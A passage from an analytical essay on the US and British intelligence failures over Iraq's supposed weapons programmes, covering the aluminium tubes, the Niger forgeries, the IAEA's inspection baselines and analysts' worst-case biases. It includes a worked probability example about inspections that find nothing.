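The CIA then had contractors spin the tubes to see if they could survive as rotors. An early test reached 60,000 revolutions a minute, and the agencies included it in the estimate as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. In January 2003 the CIA reported that a tube had run for two hours at 90,000, about the speed a Zippe machine of that diameter would need. After questions from the Energy Department, it issued a correction in May, when the invasion was already over. In 31 tests, one tube had run at 90,000 for 65 minutes without visible damage, and three others had reached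 between 95,000 and 100,100 and deformed.

The CIA thought these results showed that the tubes were strong enough. The Energy Department disagreed. It wanted a rotor to survive about 20 per cent above its working speed, or roughly 108,000 revolutions a minute, because a real one has to run for years. It concluded that the tested tubes had structural flaws that would have ruled them out.

The tests could not have settled the dispute anyway, because all the agencies already agreed that well-made tubes of this alloy could serve as rotors. They disagreed about whether Iraq would choose such a poor option. The CIA's centrifuge analyst, when asked why the agency had not brought the Energy Department into the testing, told the committee that it had been "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

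### How the army's analysts misjudged the rocket

To rule out rockets, the CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's specialists in conventional weapons. In September 2002 the center called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were rocket bodies, because it thought the walls were too thick and the tolerances too tight.

The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received its papers and had no access to the IAEA's information. According to *Case Study*, the center also did not know the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. Fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, used the tubes' alloy in their rockets. The center later conceded that light rockets of this type typically use this alloy.

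In November 2002 the center produced a chart to show that Iraq's tolerances were much tighter than those of American rockets, including the Mark 66. The Energy Department objected that the chart left out 25 pages of further tolerances for the Mark 66, which showed that the American rocket was made more precisely than the Iraqi one.

The center's mistaken assessment made CIA analysts more confident, because they took it as expert support for their own view. On 16 September 2002, they gave it to outside contractors along with a stack of other material. The contractors discussed the data with no other agency and delivered a paper supporting the CIA the next day. Their opinion was therefore much less independent than it might have seemed.

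Kelley, the IAEA team's former deputy for analysis, argues in his SIPRI essay that the CIA asked the wrong people about the aluminium tubes. He thinks the Air Force Research Laboratory could have recognised that they were suitable for the Medusa, an aircraft weapon.

The CIA could also have compared the tubes with the Medusa's specifications. One of its officers suggested getting them, but in early September 2002 the agency declined on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The commission found that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon's intelligence agency obtained the specifications until well after the invasion began. The CIA's centrifuge analyst, however, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had asked the foreign government for them twice and received nothing. Both accounts may be true, but neither explains why the agency was so confident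 without the specifications.

### How the inspectors explained the tolerances

The IAEA investigated whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets. For the centrifuge question, it assembled a team of international specialists in centrifuge manufacturing. For the rocket question, its inspectors visited production and storage sites, sampled the tubes, reviewed purchase contracts and interviewed staff. Kelley recalls that the nuclear inspectors had to teach themselves about small rockets.

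After two months, ElBaradei gave the Security Council an interim answer in his IAEA statement of 27 January 2003. He said that the tubes appeared consistent with rockets and would not suit centrifuges unless Iraq modified them, but that the attempt to buy them was still prohibited.

It was still unclear why Iraq had asked for more precision than a rocket of this kind needs, and why it had made its requirements stricter over time. Pentagon engineers told the Senate committee that the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets but more exact than necessary. The Energy Department suspected that inexperienced engineers were copying a foreign design and being cautious, but it could not check this from the United States.

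The inspectors could trace the tubes' specifications because they obtained design documents, procurement records and the minutes of Iraqi committees. According to ElBaradei's 7 March statement for the IAEA, these showed that Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Its first copies worked badly. The project then stalled for long periods, and several committees took it up in turn, and each changed the specifications.

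An engineer explained that the latest changes tightened the tubes' tolerances because the ministry wanted a better rocket without major changes to the design. Iraq already had all the other parts, so this was the only improvement he could make. Each change needed approval up to the minister. Inspectors followed the paperwork and found that whenever the ministry received a request to change the tolerances, potential suppliers received a matching one.

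The IAEA also cleared up a mistake about the older rocket tubes. The CIA's centrifuge analyst believed laboratory tests had shown that they were not high-strength aluminium, which would have undermined the match, but the laboratory had tested other tubes from the same factory. The IAEA tested the right ones and found that they were 7075-T6, a high-strength alloy, as Iraq had said. The US government knew this by February 2003.

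On 7 March ElBaradei reported that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges. He thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way, though his staff would keep investigating.

### Oddities in the rocket explanation

The Iraq Survey Group agreed that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, after interviewing people from both the rocket program and the old centrifuge program. The former head of the centrifuge program did not think anyone in Iraq could have redesigned the centrifuge around an 81 mm aluminium rotor. He had reason to deny any nuclear purpose, but the Energy Department had pointed to similar problems before the war.

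Some of the group's findings fitted less neatly:

- The rocket program had used less precise tubes for years, and in late 2002 Iraq began making its own to a looser standard. These worked in test flights, and the army approved them in January 2003, but Iraq was still negotiating for high-precision tubes through a Syrian company when the war began.
- Iraq had looked into making the rocket bodies from steel. It rejected the idea because the rocket would have needed an almost complete redesign.
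- A foreign government reported in 2004 that someone had asked a supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not fit the launcher. The group could not establish that the request came from Iraq. It noted that Iraq already had 500 tons of thicker aluminium shafts from which it could have made larger tubes.

The group attributed much of this to bureaucracy and fear. In 2000 the head of Iraq's military industries set up a committee of 17 to make the rocket more accurate, and he wanted quick results. Some members reportedly tightened specifications to look effective. The lead production engineer feared being blamed for the cost of rejected tubes. He demanded that the wall thickness be twice as even as the rocket required, so that the tubes would pass military inspection.

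This is believable, but the group's own figures contradict at least one part of the Iraqi account. The committee's chairman said one aim was to return to the original Italian design, yet the Italian tolerances were looser. The Medusa's outer diameter could vary by 0.4 mm, while the committee allowed only 0.1 mm.

Iraq also wrongly told the IAEA, in a letter dated 6 March 2003, that rockets made with the older tubes met the newer, stricter standard. A quality-control document that the group captured contradicts this. Iraq's files were therefore not entirely reliable, and the inspectors also needed the physical samples and the purchase requests.

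### Whose experts decided

The American government's own experts had worked out what the tubes were for long before the inspectors did, so the inspectors' advantage was not simply better expertise. The Energy Department doubted the centrifuge explanation on 11 April 2001, one day after the CIA published its first assessment. By 9 May it had matched the tubes to Iraq's rocket, more than 20 months before ElBaradei gave his interim view. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department. Kelley also recalls that a large share of the new inspectors in 2002 came from the US military and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories.

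Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* blames much of the error on "sheer technical incompetence". That fairly describes the army center's work and the CIA's chart, but it doesn't explain why the government as a whole got the answer wrong. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports the Senate committee's conclusion that the information the agencies already had pointed to rockets.

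The people who understood centrifuges best did not decide what the intelligence estimate said about the tubes. Officials took its majority text from a CIA paper and put the Energy and State Departments' objections in separate boxes. At the meeting to agree the estimate, the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA, although centrifuge design was not their field. Most of the CIA's reports on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002 had gone only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. The director of the CIA testified that he did not hear of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

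At the IAEA, centrifuge specialists examined the evidence, and ElBaradei reported their conclusion to the Security Council. The inspectors' advantage was therefore partly organisational, and a government could in principle copy it by letting its own specialists decide technical questions. The inspectors also had access to Iraq's engineers and committee files, which a government could not have matched as easily. They used it to document the explanation for the tolerances that the Energy Department had guessed.

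Technical skill did not guarantee a good overall judgement either. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission called this position flawed because the remaining evidence was thin. A department analyst admitted to the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting."

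The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth. It agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes and was more careful about everything else. It believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain related capabilities, but it found no "compelling case" for a full program and refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

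### The magnets

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies also counted Iraq's attempt to buy a factory to make magnets, which can be used in centrifuge bearings, as evidence of a nuclear program. They wrongly stated that many of the staff involved had worked on centrifuges before 1991. According to *Case Study*, these staff came from a separate program that had tried to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. The agencies' sources had also indicated that the new factory was probably for missiles.

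IAEA specialists familiar with centrifuge magnets checked Iraq's engineering drawings, visited its factories and analysed samples from its stock of magnets, which included twelve designs. The IAEA said in its final account that Iraq had not acquired the ability to make the magnets a centrifuge needs, though enquiries with foreign manufacturers were continuing.

The Iraq Survey Group found no link to a centrifuge program either, but it could not fully determine what the factory was for. Iraq had signed contracts with a Romanian company in 2000 and a Belarusian company in 2001. The Romanian contract covered magnets in a range of sizes that could have included centrifuge parts. Iraqi officials told the group that buying magnets would have been cheaper than making them, which weakens the economic case the IAEA's experts had accepted. The officials said they had wanted experience running the production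 lines.

### The Niger documents

Assessing the uranium story required much less technical knowledge. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore. One report included what the service called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed deal.

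The State Department's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that month that it seriously doubted the papers were genuine. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until months later. They kept telling officials about the uranium deal without mentioning the doubts, and nobody in the intelligence agencies asked for the claim to come out of President Bush's State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. The day before the speech, ElBaradei had told the Security Council that the IAEA did not have enough information about the uranium reports and would like more.

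The IAEA therefore seems to have waited more than three months for documents that the US government already held. Kelley says that someone in the State Department eventually passed them on unofficially, and that the IAEA's team leader showed within hours that they were crude forgeries. ElBaradei told the Security Council that several states had provided documents. The commission confirms that the IAEA immediately recognised the ones it received from the United States as forgeries.

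The forger had made basic mistakes. The papers had the wrong letterheads, false signatures, irregular stamps, and wrong titles for officials and government bodies. The document describing the agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision and referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The IAEA also compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, questioned both governments, and had outside experts confirm its conclusion.

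None of this required access to Iraqi sites, and the CIA could have done most of it in October. When its analysts finally examined the documents, they agreed that the papers were fakes. The agency withdrew its three original reports in early April 2003, about two weeks after the invasion began.

The IAEA acknowledged in its final account that the forgery did not prove Iraq had never looked for uranium. A former prime minister of Niger had told an American envoy that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean uranium but let the matter drop because of the UN sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found one offer of uranium, made by a Ugandan businessman in 2001 to the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi, which told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions.

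## Records built up over years of inspection

The match between the aluminium tubes and Iraq's rocket depended on dimensions that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. By the time inspectors left in 1998, they had built up a large baseline record of Iraq's sites, equipment, materials and specialists, which they could use to spot later changes.

### How a baseline works

Inspectors start by listing what a weapons program would need, such as precision machine tools, uranium, suitable buildings and people with the right skills. They then tag or seal what they can. A numbered tag lets them recognise a particular machine on a later visit, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or storeroom since the inspectors closed it. The owner can still move or use these things, but tags and seals make it harder to do so unnoticed.

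The inspected state also has to report changes. Iraq needed approval to move listed equipment or put a monitored building to a new use. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), Iraq made 51 such requests in the year to August 1998. The agency approved 46, refused two and wanted more information on the other three.

A lathe that can make centrifuge parts can also make pump parts, and it is hard to prove which its owner intends to make. Under this rule, inspectors could instead check whether the lathe was where it should be, which is much easier. If Iraq had moved one without permission, it would have had to explain why, whatever the machine was for.

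The baseline included measurements. In late 1997 the IAEA spent 20 days recording levels of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can boost the power of a nuclear weapon. It also took sections of trees to help date any past tritium work. Helicopters carrying radiation detectors flew over some of the same sites in 1997 and 1998, and the readings showed no statistically significant change.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq refused to deal with American inspectors, and the IAEA stopped monitoring for about three weeks. When its staff returned, they had to restore "continuity of knowledge", the agency's term for an unbroken account of where everything was. With extra people, they carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days. They found that Iraq had declared every movement of equipment and material they could detect, and had put everything back.

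### The coherent picture

By October 1997 the IAEA could describe nearly all of the nuclear program Iraq had run before the 1991 war. It called this a "technically coherent picture" because the known plants, documents and testimony were consistent with one another.

The sizes of the plants were part of the evidence. Dillon and Baute, who both led the IAEA Action Team, explain in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the main facilities matched each other in capacity and production targets. They calculate that Iraq's two electromagnetic enrichment plants, working from natural uranium, would have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon. Comparing capacities can also point to something inspectors have not seen. For example, if Iraq had built a plant to supply far more uranium than its known enrichment plants could use, it might have had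 another enrichment plant.

Inspectors used the program's paperwork in a similar way. Its main project had produced 1,574 technical reports. In September 1991, inspectors found about 1,300 of them in a building in Baghdad, although Iraqi officials removed some. According to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), the team came to understand Iraq's document system well enough to insist on getting the missing originals.

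In 1995 the IAEA still had two large gaps in its knowledge: how far Iraq had got in designing a weapon, and where it had based its centrifuge work. That August, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it released a large collection of documents, including an optical disc that appeared to hold all the project's reports on weapon design. The IAEA then rejected Iraq's 74-page declaration and spent two years obtaining a fuller one, which ran to more than 2,000 pages with its appendices.

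The inspectors were lucky that Kamel defected in 1995, since they might otherwise have waited much longer for these answers. But after four years of work, they knew enough to check the new documents against the records they already had, which someone starting that year could not have done.

The inspection effort was modest for a whole country. The National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), a paper by the Iraqi body that dealt with inspectors, counts 34 IAEA teams and 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997. It gives a total of 5,057 person-days, excluding routine monitoring, or about 14 years of one person's time.

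The IAEA's knowledge of Iraq's nuclear program was incomplete. In December 1997 the IAEA (1997) told the Security Council that it wanted to clear up five remaining matters, partly to be surer that it had not missed any activities. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 digest by the Federation of American Scientists, records the agency's warnings that Iraq might have duplicate facilities and had probably kept some documents and important components. The agency was right about the documents. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had never given inspectors all the centrifuge documents it had obtained from German engineers. But the group found no continuing program connected to the missing documents, so the IAEA's main conclusion held.

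UNMOVIC started from a weaker position than the IAEA in 2002, which helps explain why it was more cautious. The IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues when it left Iraq in 1998, although it still had questions about the old program. UNMOVIC could check whether a tagged machine had moved, but it had no reliable starting figure for some of the old chemical and biological weapons.

### How the IAEA nearly lost its knowledge

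The Security Council first gave the IAEA deadlines of a few weeks, and most people seem to have expected the job to take a few months. The agency began with three professionals and borrowed inspectors and outside experts as needed. So many people left at the end of 1993 that only the team leader remained. Baute recalls that the newcomers had to rebuild the team's knowledge.

Inspectors put the important information into structured databases. They gave colleagues access to it unless it was sensitive enough to need stricter limits, so that less would depend on any one person's memory.

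The same problem returned during the four years without inspections. By November 2002 Baute, who by then directed the IAEA's Iraq office, was almost the only senior person left from the inspections of 1994–1998. The agency had kept the office open with fewer staff and hired urgently when inspections resumed. This time the new staff had databases of sites, equipment and personnel. Baute says these records and help from former inspectors allowed the IAEA to deal with most governments' concerns within three months.

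Baute was describing his own office's success, but the speed of the inspections supports what he said. His account also suggests the databases were not enough by themselves, since the agency still wanted people who had been to the sites before.

American intelligence agencies had more trouble finding their own information. The CIA restricted some reports from human sources to small groups of readers. When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked for the reports on Iraq's weapons, officials could not promise that they had handed over everything, because searching all the restricted collections was difficult. The CIA had good reason to protect its sources, who could have been killed if Iraq had identified them. But the committee found that the restrictions also kept important information from analysts who needed it.

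### What the records showed in 2002–2003

Records from earlier inspections allowed the IAEA to check four years of possible changes in a few months. The IAEA's final report said it had accounted for every critical machine tool that earlier inspectors had examined and tagged. It also found new machine tools at a few sites, and Iraq had upgraded machines at a few others that had not worked in 1998. Without the old records, inspectors would have struggled to tell the new and restored machines from ones that had been running all along.

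The uranium was easier to check. In February 1994 the IAEA finished removing all known material that Iraq could use directly in a bomb. It also sealed the remaining known uranium, which was natural, depleted or only slightly enriched. Between 9 and 11 December 2002, inspectors visited the store at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, where they counted the items, checked the tags, weighed material and measured its enrichment. They found no discrepancies. This was strong evidence that Iraq had not used that stock for a secret program, but it could not rule out uranium from elsewhere, so the Niger story still needed investigating.

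The records also helped with the HMX explosive that Iraq had moved during the gap in inspections, because inspectors knew from the old figure exactly how much to ask about.

People are harder to track than machines. Iraq gave the IAEA an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear program, with their current workplaces. Inspectors compared the list with what they knew of the staff's former jobs and interviewed centrifuge experts. Less than a third of the group that had done all of Iraq's centrifuge research between 1987 and 1991 still worked at its successor company. The IAEA concluded that Iraq had largely broken up its core of centrifuge expertise.

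The October 2002 estimate, by contrast, cited signs that Iraq was bringing its nuclear specialists back together. The Senate committee found that the underlying intelligence showed former nuclear scientists still working at their old organisations, but did not show any recent regrouping.

The Iraq Survey Group broadly confirmed the IAEA's view of the workforce. According to *Case Study*, the group found that Iraq's nuclear expertise had decayed after 1991 and that many scientists had left for better prospects abroad. But Saddam had raised salaries at the state nuclear and military-industrial bodies in the late 1990s, and many engineers from the electromagnetic program had jobs that could preserve their skills. A staff list is good evidence of whether a team still exists, but much weaker evidence of whether a government could reassemble one. The IAEA had always based its monitoring plan on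 the assumption that Iraq knew how to build a weapon.

### Old records and familiar places

A baseline can become badly out of date in four years. Baute points out that Iraq made a great deal of nuclear progress between 1987 and 1990. He thought it could have done much less between 1998 and 2002, because it started with far fewer assets and was under sanctions. How long a baseline stays useful therefore depends partly on how quickly the inspected state can build something new.

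The IAEA tried to keep its records current from abroad. High-resolution commercial satellite images became available at the end of 1999, and in May 2002 the Security Council assigned the agency to review contracts for exports to Iraq. By the end of March 2003, the IAEA had examined 9,965 contract communications and found prohibited items in nine. The reviews helped the agency understand what Iraq was buying, but even combined with reports of secret purchases, they could not show what was happening inside the country.

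For some materials, a baseline goes out of date within weeks. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. After the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it could not check Iran's stock, and by the end of July it was telling Iran that verification was overdue (IAEA, 2026). Satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to a later IAEA report (2026). In February 2026 the agency asked to enter and verify the inventory. It had a record of what Iran once held there, but it could not tell from the images whether the uranium had been moved.

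A baseline can also encourage inspectors to keep returning to places they already know. Before 1991, the IAEA made a similar mistake by checking only the nuclear material and installations that Iraq declared. Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors were already visiting.

The monitoring plan of the 1990s tried to correct this. In an article for the IAEA after seven years of inspections, ElBaradei wrote that monitoring aimed both to check that Iraq did not misuse its known assets and to search the whole country for signs of banned work. He thought the second aim was perhaps more important. In the year to August 1998, inspectors visited about 180 locations, 66 of them new. They also went with UNSCOM to "capable" sites, which had equipment that could be useful for weapons but showed no sign of wrongdoing.

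In August 1998, Iraq said inspectors could continue routine monitoring at the sites it regularly declared, but could no longer inspect capable sites or any others, except to take environmental samples and measure radiation. ElBaradei told the Security Council that monitoring under these limits gave much less assurance than the full plan.

About 18 per cent of the locations the IAEA inspected in 2002–2003 were new, compared with more than a third in 1997–1998. Its evidence was therefore stronger for old nuclear sites than for the rest of Iraq.

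### The agencies' own dependence on inspectors

American intelligence agencies had relied on the inspectors' records too. The Senate committee found that most of what the agencies knew about Iraq's weapons after the 1991 war came from UNSCOM's inspections or from work done with or for the inspectors. A senior official responsible for collecting intelligence said it was "very difficult to overstate" how much they had used the inspectors' output.

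This was a sensible use of good information, but the agencies had not prepared for losing it. The committee found that after 1998 the agencies had no human source in Iraq reporting on its weapons programs. A CIA officer explained that it took "a rare officer" to survive scrutiny there for long. The committee accepted that the work was dangerous, but blamed the lack of sources more on poor management and aversion to risk than on a shortage of money.

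The agencies tried to catch up. They completed a study of the gaps in June 2000, and in September 2001 the CIA set up a task force to recruit more sources. Before that, the part of the CIA that handled human sources had at times had fewer than six people working on Iraq. The task force's recruits produced more than 400 reports, compared with 90 in 2000, but a senior CIA official admitted that the agency never gained direct access to the weapons programs.

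The extra collection may have made the assessments worse. Several analysts cited reports from after late 2000 as important evidence that Iraq had stepped up its weapons work. By then the agencies were collecting more, so they could have seen more activity even if Iraq was doing nothing new. One analyst told the committee that regular meetings allowed people to correct for this. Others had not noticed the increase in collection, so they could hardly have corrected for it. Inspectors are less prone to this error when they work from a fixed list, because visiting a factory twice as often does not double the number of tagged machines in it.

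The agencies also lacked a reliable starting date for their forecasts. In October 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a nuclear weapon, assuming some foreign help. But according to *Case Study*, they could not say whether that period had already begun.

The agencies failed partly because inspections had ended, so their failure does not show how well they would have done with inspectors still reporting from Iraq. The inspectors also owed some of their success to governments, which Baute says gave the IAEA much more information after 1995, once they trusted it to handle what they sent.

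But the loss of inspectors does less to explain the agencies' confidence than their ignorance. The IAEA had published its findings, and in 1999 a UN panel agreed that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programs. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic chapter on American intelligence and Iraq's nuclear disarmament, quotes a CIA report to Congress from the same year. The CIA said it had no direct evidence that Iraq had used the inspectors' absence to rebuild its weapons programs, but considered this "likely" because of Iraq's past behaviour.

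The agencies stayed more cautious about nuclear weapons for a while. In December 2000, two years after the inspectors left, they still judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards restarting its program. Most of them changed their minds after learning about the aluminium tubes in 2001.

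## Incentives to assume the worst

An intelligence agency can miss a real weapons program or warn of one that does not exist, and it usually gets more blame for missing a real one. People eventually discover a missed program, perhaps through a test explosion, and ask why nobody warned them. A false alarm may never be exposed. If no weapons appear, the agency can suggest that its warning deterred the other state or that the weapons are well hidden, and these claims are hard to disprove without searching the country.

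Some pessimism is sensible. If a commander thinks that meeting a gas attack without protective suits would be nine times as bad as carrying the suits unnecessarily, he should order troops to carry them whenever he puts the chance of an attack above 10 per cent. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, similarly argues that it would have been highly irresponsible to send troops into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. But an attack with a 10 per cent chance is still unlikely, and an analyst who reports it as likely has mistaken a reason for taking precautions for evidence that an attack is likely.

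Around the time of the 1991 war, British analysts estimated that Iraq's plants could make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons a year. They assumed two years of production at full capacity, which gave a total of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, the Butler Review called the upper end of this estimate a worst case. Analysts kept using the estimate in later assessments, but after May 1991 they no longer made clear how they had reached it. Any Iraqi declaration of a smaller amount would then have looked like a lie, even if it was true.

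### The shocks of 1991 and 2001

In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq had such a program, and that it was far larger than any intelligence organisation had thought. In *Case Study*, the US commission calls this a "humbling discovery" that strongly influenced assessments through the early 1990s and afterwards.

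Iraq then reinforced the lesson by hiding what it could and usually giving way only when inspectors caught it cheating. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, observes that people who assumed Iraq had more weapons than it declared "were rarely proved wrong". But inspectors were destroying what they found, so each year Iraq had less left to hide and past experience became a worse guide to what remained.

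The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that past under-estimates had a more lasting effect on British assessments than past over-estimates, although both deserved attention. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes the British government's agreed assessments, lowered its estimates of Iraq's capabilities until about 1995, then grew more suspicious, especially about chemical and biological weapons.

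The British agencies still did some good work despite this incentive. The Butler Review praises most of the JIC's nuclear assessments, which admitted earlier mistakes and considered alternative explanations. British intelligence also judged Libya's nuclear program well. The JIC was not very worried about it at first, but grew more concerned as it received detailed evidence about Libya's suppliers. Fear of missing a threat probably does the most damage where evidence is thin, as it was on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after 1998.

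The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments less willing to accept risk. Tony Blair told the committee that he had become less tolerant of Iraq's weapons programs, although Iraq had not dramatically stepped them up. The committee found no recent intelligence that would by itself have made Iraq a more immediate concern than some other countries.

In the United States, critics blamed the agencies for failing to put together scattered clues before the September 11 attacks. According to the commission, the problem on Iraq was different, because most analysts already agreed with each other and made the evidence fit their view. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports about mobile biological plants reversed this, because the analysts reasoned that if Iraq was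 making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. Much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons therefore depended on reports about biological weapons that turned out to be invented.

### Who had to prove what

The commission thought it was reasonable, given Saddam's record, for analysts to hypothesize that he had kept some weapons. It criticized them because the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption" and they then demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, instead of proof that it did.

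The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could have concluded Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program only if a very well-placed, reliable human source had given them specific information. The agencies had no source of their own inside the weapons programs, so the analysts had in effect ruled out the correct answer before inspectors returned.

UN resolutions and American policy both required Iraq to show that it had disarmed. That burden of proof makes sense for judging whether Iraq had met its obligation, but Blix reminded the Security Council that whether it still had weapons was a separate question. The commission thought the agencies should have used a more objective standard than their government's policy.

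The commission also criticised analysts for never seriously considering that Saddam might be telling the truth. It doubted that doing so would have changed their conclusion, since specialists on Iraqi politics also assumed he was lying. But considering the possibility might have made the analysts check the weaker evidence more carefully.

### Denials and missing evidence

Once analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, they could explain away almost anything that suggested otherwise. When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the army's ground intelligence center called this a "cover story", though the tubes matched a rocket Iraq had declared years earlier. When satellite images from 2001 contradicted Curveball's account of the mobile plants, analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory about the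 tubes that was almost impossible to disprove.

Analysts also made little use of evidence that failed to show weapons. Between June 2000 and January 2003, specialised technical sensors produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraq's suspected weapons, none of which gave a definitive sign of weapons activity. The reports had little influence on the assessments, which the commission blamed partly on analysts' habit of discounting contrary information and partly on their unfamiliarity with the sensors.

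Some of Iraq's attempts to comply looked like concealment too. American intelligence intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived, and Powell presented them to the Security Council as evidence of a cover-up. Drawing on research in captured Iraqi records, Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, explains that the government was worried that residue from a program that had ended long before would give inspectors a false positive. Without those records, an analyst could hardly have told the two motives apart, so the intercepts should have counted for much less than they did.

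Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, so the analysts' suspicion was understandable. But their evidence of current deception came from fewer sources than it seemed to. According to the Butler Review, two sources supplied more than four-fifths of the influential human reports on the subject in Britain, and one of them supplied two-thirds. The agencies believed both men were reliable on other matters and tended to assume they were reliable on this too. After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service came to doubt the one who had supplied fewer reports.

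### What three empty visits should do to a belief

A calculation shows how much depends on the assumption about concealment. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that an informant is reliable, and inspectors visit a site the informant named. They have a 70 per cent chance of finding traces of weapons work if the informant is reliable, and will find nothing if he is not.

The inspectors find nothing. The probability that the informant was sound and they missed the traces was 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that he was unsound was 0.20. The chance that he is sound is now 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.20), or about 55 per cent. Two more visits that find nothing would lower it to about 10 per cent, if the visits are independent.

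Now suppose the analyst believes that Iraq would hide the evidence successfully on 95 per cent of visits, even when the informant is reliable. The calculation is the same, but each visit that finds nothing changes the analyst's estimate very little.

| Empty visits so far | Belief if a visit would find traces 70% of the time | Belief if concealment defeats 95% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
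| 1 | 55% | 79% |
| 2 | 26% | 78% |
| 3 | 10% | 77% |

Under the second assumption, the analyst's estimate would fall to 10 per cent only after about 70 visits in which inspectors found nothing, and in practice the war would start before they completed that many.

The 95 per cent figure could be right for a box of documents, but it needs its own evidence, and it is much less believable for a large chemical stockpile. It also matters whether the visits are independent. If an official had secretly warned every site, the analyst might learn little more from three empty visits than from one.

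Most analysts would be unsure how good the concealment was. Suppose an analyst splits the original 80 per cent equally between a sound informant with ordinary concealment (the 70 per cent case) and a sound informant with near-perfect concealment (the 95 per cent case). After three empty visits, the first possibility falls from 40 per cent to 2 per cent, while the second rises from 40 per cent to 62 per cent. The analyst is right to believe more strongly that Iraq is hiding things expertly, but his total belief in the informant has still fallen from 80 per cent to 64 per cent.

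If inspectors are even slightly more likely to find traces when an informant's report is true, then finding nothing should lower the overall probability that it is true. According to the commission, analysts who met contradictory information took it as evidence that Iraq was still concealing weapons rather than as a sign that they might be wrong. They seem to have recognized that skilled concealment had become a better explanation, but missed that their overall case had become weaker.

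### No reassessment in early 2003

The inspections gave both governments a chance to correct their estimates before the war. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that British policymakers and intelligence agencies did not formally re-evaluate their intelligence as UNMOVIC's visits produced generally negative results. Officials worried in writing about the lack of strong evidence, but mainly because of its effect on public and international opinion. They seem to have assumed that the intelligence was right and that inspectors had not confirmed it because of Iraqi concealment and UNMOVIC's weaknesses.

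UNMOVIC's discoveries matched one British source's information reasonably well, and Iraq was not cooperating fully, so there were some reasons to keep believing the intelligence. But leads from the other British sources had come to nothing. All of this was reason to re-evaluate the intelligence, which would have meant comparing the sources and keeping the better ones.

The JIC also paid surprisingly little attention to Iraq's declaration of December 2002. It produced an initial assessment within 11 days and never returned to the subject, although Britain's legal case for war depended on whether Iraq was complying.

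An essay for FPRI, an American foreign policy think tank, suggests that the agencies did not reconsider partly because they would have had to admit publicly that they had been wrong. Both governments had published versions of their estimates in the autumn of 2002. The timing fits this explanation, but the agencies' private assumptions about concealment would probably have kept them from reconsidering even if the estimates had never been published.

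### The dispute over political pressure

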